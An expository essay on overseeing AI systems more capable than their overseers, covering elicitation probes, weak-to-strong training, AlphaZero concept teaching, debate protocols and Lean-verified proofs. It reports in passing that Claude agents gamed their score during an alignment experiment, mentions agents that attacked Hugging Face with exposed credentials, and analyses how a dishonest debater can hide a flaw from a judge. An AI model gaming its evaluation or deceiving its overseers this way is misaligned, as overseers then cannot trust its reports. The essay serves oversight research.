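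A language model can hold information about both the correct answer to a question and the answer it will give. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), one probe predicted the correct option and another predicted the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model was, and the second was often over 90% accurate.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

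*Weak-to-strong generalisation* changes the model instead of reading its activations. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than they are. They hoped the strong model would work out what the weak one was trying to teach, without copying its mistakes. Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

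PGR = (result with weak labels − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student gets 81% after training on the teacher's labels and 90% after training on correct ones, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher. OpenAI's best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, using a teacher of about GPT-2's ability. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

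Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much higher figure for two small models. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. Claude agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Their work took about 800 hours combined across the agents and cost about $18,000. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

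The agents also had a server that scored their attempts, so they could discard methods that didn't work. A real overseer can't build such a server for questions that nobody can answer, because every term in the PGR depends on correct answers. Anthropic similarly distinguishes problems whose outcomes can be graded from those that can't, and admits that the agents gamed their score in ways it hadn't anticipated.

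### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with the teacher as well. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), has a model label a set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from all the others. It searches for the labels that maximise

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

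where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets how much predictability matters. Take four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Labelling them false, true, false and true contradicts nothing and fits a single idea of harmlessness. The opposite labels don't contradict one another either, but the model finds them less likely. After the search, the model trains on the labels it has chosen.

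| Accuracy | Contrast-consistent search | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels in the last row came from individual people and contained mistakes, but those in the other two rows were correct. Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with files that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced it with separate code. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later compared ICM with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One of these methods, which repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels, produced labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

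Wen and colleagues also tried a task that people find hard, deciding which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators got 60% right, while ICM got about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. But ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, since the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality.

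*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for both results. Searching for coherent labels amounts to searching for the labels with the shortest description, given what the model learned from its original training text. This works best when that text is a good guide to the task. An overseer using the method will therefore find the truth where it is the simplest pattern in the model's picture of the world, but another pattern may be simpler.

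### When another pattern is easier to find

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues created datasets with competing patterns for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In one, they gave the model correct and incorrect maths solutions and mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most elicitation methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another, the model had to judge whether politicians' statements were accurate, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

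They also tested methods on sequences of computer commands, a few of which were malicious. This is closer to what an overseer would need, because most of the commands an AI agent runs are harmless. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. That method, a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, had an 87% chance with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

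Methods also failed to detect questions without a factual answer, labelling political opinions true or false about as confidently as maths solutions. Combining several methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because without correct answers to compare against, nobody would see the accuracy fall. They didn't test models that deliberately interfere with attempts to extract their knowledge, or methods that retrain the model.

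### The answer key

All these measurements depend on an answer key. Gekhman and colleagues took their correct answers from a public database, Villuri and colleagues from the rules of logic, and Wen and colleagues, for the blog posts, from what the bloggers had written about themselves. Each gap is therefore between what a model stated and what somebody could look up or work out. If nobody can sort the candidate answers into correct and wrong, K can't be calculated. The average gap of 40% can't be used to estimate, or even set a minimum for, how much a model knows that nobody can check.

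Success on checkable facts could still be evidence about facts we can't check. The model that sorted blog posts saw no labels and did much better than the annotators, so it wasn't just imitating them. The probe trained on numbers suggests that, at least in the larger model, something it learned about true and false statements also applies to very different questions. If a method keeps working as questions become harder and less like its training examples, that is some reason to trust it on questions slightly beyond those we can check.

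The weakness in this argument is that a human simulator, which tracks well-informed opinion, could score as well as a direct translator, which tracks the truth. Someone who had studied thousands of blogs might notice the same differences between men's and women's writing that the model did. If a method answers 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). But this estimate doesn't apply to questions nobody can check, because they could not have been among the 300.

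A better test would use questions that experts once got wrong. As with long-range forecasts, researchers could train a model only on old text and see whether a probe's answers match what experts believed at the time or what they later found out. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the old text might not contain enough evidence for any model to work out the truth. A success would be just as hard to interpret if the training text included a few later documents, so researchers would have to know exactly what was in it. According to *LUMOS* (2026), studies of models' knowledge rarely check this.

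## Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Chess questions have correct answers that don't depend on what experts believe, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw that anyone who knows the rules can check. Chess programs have long been stronger than the best human players, so they may well contain chess knowledge that no person has. Researchers can try to extract some of this knowledge, teach it to people and test whether those people learn it.

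The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Like AlphaGo Zero, it combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the network had still developed many of the concepts human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts human players don't use.

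### Finding a concept without a name for it

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and they assume the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. A probe can find such a direction from labelled examples, but nobody can label examples of an unknown concept. The researchers therefore used AlphaZero's own search, which compares many sequences of moves in each position and chooses one. They paired the chosen line with one that the search rated worse, and looked for a direction along which the activations were consistently higher for the chosen line.

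Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after *t* moves of the worse one. The concept is the list of weights *v* that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising it pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so the calculation needs some margin between the two sides. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

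Suppose the network had only three activations, with values of (2, 5, 7) and then (4, 1, 8) along the preferred line, and (3, 4, 2) and then (1, 6, 3) along the worse line. Only the third number is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so a *v* with all its weight on the third activation would work. The researchers searched layers with 16,384 activations each, where many different directions could fit a single pair of lines by chance. To rule out some of these directions, they also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off later.

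They also tried to pick positions where AlphaZero was likely to be using an advanced concept. They kept positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart on chess's standard Elo scale, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% of the points against the weaker one.

### Two filters

Many of the directions this search produced were useless for teaching, because some represented ideas people already had and others applied to only one position. The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they found other positions, which they call *prototypes*, in which the same inequalities held. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the teacher on some of the prototypes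 and tested it on the rest.

As a control, the researchers also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much more when trained on a concept's prototypes. In the cases the paper presents, the student learned as much about the concept from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from *k* of these directions:

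novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried. The first filter had removed 97.6% of the candidates, and this one removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

The novelty score depends on which positions people reach, which isn't quite the same as what they know. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from grandmasters' games in 7,857. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. But a grandmaster might understand a type of position and still avoid it, for instance because it is hard to play when short of time.

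### Testing the grandmasters

Lichess' blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* identifies the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each was tested on three or four concepts that none of the others were, with four puzzles per concept. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and never told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

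The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster played a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5. This provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, which weakens the king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. With the pawn still on h7, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this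 concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one measurement, the paper's counts give a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the average much less certain. As a rougher check, if the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight would be improvements about 5% of the time.

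The researchers compared training the network on prototypes with training it on random positions, but they describe no equivalent control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests. The third-phase puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general rather than taught them any particular concept. They think this is less likely for players who already search for unusual ideas all the time, and they call the study a proof of concept.

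The Lichess post also raises the possibility that a strong player may know the relevant idea and still reject the right move after missing something several moves later. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, and the hard part is seeing that the queen sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6. If the grandmasters failed because AlphaZero calculates better, the puzzles don't reveal a missing concept. Schut and colleagues agree that players know the individual ideas from other contexts, but argue that how AlphaZero combines them and when it applies them are new. The grandmasters called some moves "something new" and "not natural", which fits this reading somewhat better, but comments from four people can't settle the question.

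### What the results of games reveal

AlphaZero learned everything it knew about chess from the rules and the results of its games. In that sense its knowledge was grounded in observation, as the argument about planets requires. But a game's result comes after dozens of decisions by each player and provides very little information about any one decision.

People can test a single move by playing many games from the position it leads to. If one move scores 55% on average and another 50%, telling them apart with reasonable confidence could take about 800 games with each. The players also have to be good enough to follow the move up correctly. Someone who moves the bishop to g5 but doesn't see the queen sacrifice may do no better than someone who moves it straight to e3. For moves that only AlphaZero understands, AlphaZero would probably have to play the test games itself. This takes little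 compute in chess, and the rules determine who wins each game.

For years, chess players have been able to ask a program for the best move in any position and get an answer without an explanation. The reason the move is better can stay out of reach until someone extracts it. The answer is enough for players who only want the best move, but they need the reason to play well without the program or to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar position.

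An overseer might also want the reason in order to find out what a plan is for. Chess can't test this, because AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result of the game and everyone knows what a win is. A system that manages a company could make the same profitable decision for any of several aims.

The grandmaster study tested an explanation much as Flint's astronomers could, by checking whether it helped someone else make predictions. The explanation was a set of worked examples, and the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions. They could have found the right moves through different reasoning from AlphaZero's. The test also took a lot of time from some of the world's strongest players and covered only 13 concepts.

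Even after the teaching, nobody had a good description of the concepts. Schut and colleagues wrote their own summaries and warned that these might miss some of the concepts' depth. To learn more, they drew a graph linking each discovered concept to ones people had already named. The concept in the bishop puzzle was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which helps a little but wouldn't let anyone reconstruct it.

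### Concepts that the filters removed

The researchers report the 97.6% figure for the step where they chose a student that didn't already agree with the teacher, so it doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people can't learn. Many of the discarded directions may have been things that weak versions of AlphaZero already knew, or patterns that fitted one position and meant nothing. The researchers don't report how many were real concepts that the student couldn't learn.

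But the method would discard those too, because it keeps a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn it from a small set of examples. The tests used concepts that had passed this filter, so the study can show that some of what AlphaZero knows is teachable, but it can't estimate how much isn't. The filter is also an imperfect guide to what people can learn. A network with AlphaZero's architecture had learned all 13 concepts, but the grandmasters showed no improvement on five of them.

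The search had already missed other concepts before any filtering. It could find only concepts that the network represents as a single sparse direction, and it looked for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several.

This selection makes sense for teaching chess, because a coach can start with whatever is easiest to explain. But an overseer judging an AI system's plan for defending a computer network needs to understand whichever ideas the plan depends on, and the filter might remove those ideas.

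A better-equipped overseer could recover some of these concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest giving people unlimited time and letting them play their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects those moves. A larger study could also teach several players the same concepts and compare them with players who studied random positions. All of this requires access to the model. The researchers had the weights, the search records and earlier versions from training, but couldn't share AlphaZero's code or games because these are proprietary.

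### Other attempts to learn from machines

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with a control group. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network in which each link gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, but a simple learning program found the strategy easily after practising on 1,000 networks.

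The researchers divided the participants into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines. Later players saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying on their own. In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 groups with machines, people learned it in every later generation. In the other six, people learned it from the machines but didn't pass it on permanently.

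People in the machine groups scored about 405 points more than the others in the first generation after the machines, and still about 229 more in the fourth. Many had understood the strategy, since between 30% and 50% of them also described it in writing. But this strategy is much easier to teach than a plan that even a grandmaster has to analyse in depth, because it fits in one sentence and the researchers designed the task so that people could learn it.

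The experiment also depended on learners seeing the players' scores. Ninety percent of the first learners chose to copy a machine because it had scored well, though they didn't know for certain that it was a machine. In a computer simulation of the same process, adding machines helped when learners copied the most successful player, but not when they copied someone at random. So people might not adopt a good idea from an AI system, even if they could understand it, because they couldn't see that it worked.

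Go professionals have had years to study programs stronger than themselves. Shin and colleagues (2023), cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), found that human play improved after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This is roughly how far the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. Professionals since 2016 have kept more tension in their games than earlier professionals did, and the level is now close to that of a strong Go program.

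However, the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, though it was steepest around 2016–2019. Cerioli and colleagues link the early part to the weaker Go programs of that time, but a study of past games can't separate the influence of programs from everything else that changed. Players can also learn to enter complicated positions without learning to play them well. Human errors still become more frequent as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

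The clearest failure so far is in biology. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Its predictions are far better than people could make unaided, and laboratories can check them, but they haven't given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold. Biologists use AlphaFold as a tool, much as chess players use a program that only shows the best move.

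*AI Finds A Way* points out that newer models can explain their choices in English. This should make learning from them easier, though a convincing explanation may not be the model's actual reason. Chess players could test an explanation the way Schut and colleagues tested their examples, by checking whether it helps them find the right move in positions they haven't seen.

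## Arguments too long for a person to check

Someone judging a long argument often can't test it the way chess players can test an explanation. One of Christiano's pairs of questions contrasts "Is this argument convincing?" with "Is this argument correct?" An overseer can answer the first by reading the argument and noticing whether they believe it. But a single false step can make the conclusion wrong, and in an argument with thousands of steps, the overseer may never reach it.

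Debate and formal proof could both help an overseer judge an argument that is too long to check in full. In a debate, an opponent who has studied the whole argument directs the overseer to the step that most needs checking. Software checks every step of a formal proof.

### One path through a tree of claims

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P. If an AI system supplies a proof of its answer that the judge can check in polynomial time, the judge can also answer questions in NP. If two AI systems take turns arguing, with more rounds allowed for longer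 questions, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses a half to dispute. Since her total is wrong, at least one of her two counts must be wrong too. She then splits the disputed half the same way, and they continue until they are arguing about whether a single number is prime.

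| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 76–88 | 3 | 2 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 |
| 86–88 | 1 | 0 |
| 87 | 1 | 0 |

The judge divides 87 by 3, gets 29, and rules against Alice. If she had given the correct counts, Bob could not have successfully disputed any half.

The method saves far more work on larger problems. Counting the primes up to 10³⁰ by testing a billion numbers a second would take about 30 trillion years, but a debate would need about 100 rounds of halving, and the judge would test one number. Debaters can settle how a very long simulation ends in a similar way. Alice states the simulation's state at the halfway point, and Bob disputes one of the two halves.

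*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of the debate the judge has to look at. It proves that if an efficient debate can settle a problem, the judge needs only O(log *n*) queries to the transcript, where *n* is the length of the question. Doubling the length therefore adds a fixed number of queries.

In these results, the debaters do most of the work. To know which half to dispute, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power.

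### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters would use vague language and later change what they meant, so the researchers added a cross-examination rule. With AI debaters, this means saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. In theory, this rule extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose correct answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

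The rules didn't stop a tactic that Barnes and Christiano call an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues for F in two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, step 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, step 1 is false, and logicians count step 2 as true because its condition doesn't hold. Bob may be certain that F is false, but if he can't tell whether A is true, he doesn't know which step to dispute.

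Alice can split each step into two in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and would have to check about 973 for a 95% chance. An honest argument of the same length would pass every check, so the judge learns almost nothing from a few successful checks about whether Alice's argument is honest. Bob can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent of a correct argument could say the same.

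An argument that fails only if it has many flaws is much easier to check. If a bad argument of this kind would have at least 50 false steps in every 1,000, a judge who checked about 60 steps at random would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough to check thoroughly.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate Bob's difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. In a slightly tidied version of their example, Alice claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could find the smaller factor by halving the range about 1,000 times. That would break encryption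 that depends on such numbers being hard to factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a real judge, because it looks so different from an honest one.

Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments they published had around 30 steps each, even with less than half of the argument written out. In places the debaters disagreed only slightly. For example, one gave a claim a probability of nearly 100% and the other gave it 96%. In such cases, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

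A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion might be hard to convey. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to prove it to a layperson. The researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

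Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Debaters with polynomial time can then justify only answers in MA, a complexity class like NP except that the checker can use randomness and accept a small chance of error. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP, though nobody has proved this.

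### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the honest debater's computing power as well as the judge's. It treats a debate about a question *x* as a game between two players whose expected payoffs add up to 1:

Alice's payoff = P[V(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 1]

Bob's payoff = 1 − P[V(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 1]

V is the judge's procedure, *a* and *b* are what the debaters contribute, and a result of 1 means Alice wins. The paper proves that, for the problems it covers, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when their computing time is limited.

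In the simplest case, Alice writes an argument of a million steps. Bob has time to check every step, so Alice can't hide a flaw from him. He points to the first mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

This assumes that the complete argument can be written in steps the judge could follow, and that an honest debater can work through them. An AI system may have reached its answer by a much shorter route, using concepts the judge doesn't have. Translating that route into steps a person can follow could make it far too long for any computer to work through. "Polynomial" is also a generous limit, since it includes *n*¹⁰⁰, which allows 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a question of length 10.

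*Prover-estimator debate*, proposed in 2025, is meant for arguments too long to write out. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, has published research on how an easily computed dishonest strategy can force the honest debater to solve a much harder problem. In the new protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then has to choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

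In the example with 1,024 steps, Bob can give each step a probability of about 99.9% and still reject the conclusion, because he expects one of the steps to be false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't find an estimate that is wrong by enough to help her.

Honest arguments can fail for the same reason. Suppose all 1,024 steps are true and Bob still gives each a probability of about 99.9%. If he treats them as independent, he will put the chance that they are all true at only about 37%. Alice could show that any one estimate is slightly too low, but the difference is too small to matter much. The proof therefore assumes that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with roughly as much computation as the opponent uses.

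Researchers disagreed about how much this achieves. In an online discussion, one was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. Another replied that the protocol does change the problem, because a judge might now fail to accept some true claims but needn't be fooled into accepting false ones. The second researcher also wondered whether the proof is strong enough to matter in practice, since it shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Neither protocol's proof shows that training would produce honest debaters who play well, and experiments are needed to find out how often real judges reach the right verdict.

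### Hundreds of proofs in one day

Most long mathematical proofs are not stable in this sense, because a single wrong sign can ruin the argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they are grouped into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. A typical result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, but experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

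Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The software rejects any step that doesn't follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results under fixed rules. A writer can leave a gap by typing the word "sorry" or adding an extra axiom, but both are easy to check for. The overseer doesn't have to read the proof or find it convincing.

In August, OpenAI published ten results, all with formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). About 42% of the main results in its October release had formal proofs, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November. OpenAI warned that some of those without them might contain errors.

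OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with detecting the error in the withdrawn manuscripts.

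Few of the remaining unformalised manuscripts seem to have had a full independent review. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts on number theory and found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. The best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when OpenAI released them.

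Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In an article republished by Information Age as *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". But an overseer who can't check the proof may not be able to check this criticism either.

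OpenAI can't always tell which of its model's proofs are right. In February 2026 it published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by mathematicians. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

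Selecting the most convincing proofs from many attempts makes this worse. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and gets 400 right. If a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones, they will accept 360 correct proofs and 72 wrong ones. One in six accepted proofs will be wrong, even though the reviewer rejects 98% of wrong proofs. Lean would reject all 72 if it checked them as formal proofs of the same statements. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help others judge how selective the release was.

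An overseer with more computing power could formalise more of the results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on an earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and another 17 hours on formalisation and verification. If other results are similar, formal checking may soon take less time than finding the proof. Waiting for errors to surface is much less reliable, because a false theorem may go undetected for years if nobody looks for a counterexample or notices that it conflicts with another result.

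### What the software has checked

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean normally evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, because the result must also be a natural number. A theorem about subtraction can therefore be correct in Lean and mean something different from what a reader expects. Checking a statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than checking a proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

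A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to turn the argument into Lean code, the model found the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

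They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which it had announced in September. At one point, the written proof limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

The Lean code uses *m* + 5 derivatives, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code and the written proof use different arguments to reach different limits. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models might have produced two separate proofs.

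If so, an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, once someone has checked the statement. Mathematicians who want to understand the proof or use one of its intermediate results still have to check the written version. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve.

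Another dispute was over what a proved statement meant. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, but the committee later released the Lean code. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves existence only in a weak sense. The official description of the problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize, does not accept existence in this sense as a solution unless the proof also establishes further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection shows that a proof can pass every check in Lean without establishing the result people wanted.

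### Safety questions without a formal statement

The Yang–Mills problem had an official description to compare with the code, but nobody has written a comparable description for the question "Will this plan leave people able to change course?" To prove the answer in Lean, someone would have to define people, the plan and people's ability to change course within a mathematical model of the world. The proof would apply to the real world only to the extent that the model was accurate.

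Some narrower safety questions are easier to state. A developer might prove that a program never reads another program's memory, or that a server gives private files only to users with valid credentials. These proofs would help an overseer whose AI writes security software. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had exposed, so a server that met the second condition could still have given them private files. To prevent this, the developer would need a rule about who is entitled to use a credential, which the server can't determine from the credential alone.

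Other safety questions depend on knowledge that nobody reached by step-by-step reasoning. An AI like Christiano's network defender might be right 90% of the time without being able to derive any of its warnings from axioms. Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts can also often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

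Unlike Lean, debate can handle such questions, because its judge can weigh evidence in ordinary language. But Barnes expected it to work poorly for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. She and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check through debate. They think that to supervise AI systems that make such decisions, people will need either a restricted type of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or a reason to trust what the systems have learned from data.

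## Overseers weaker than the model they oversee

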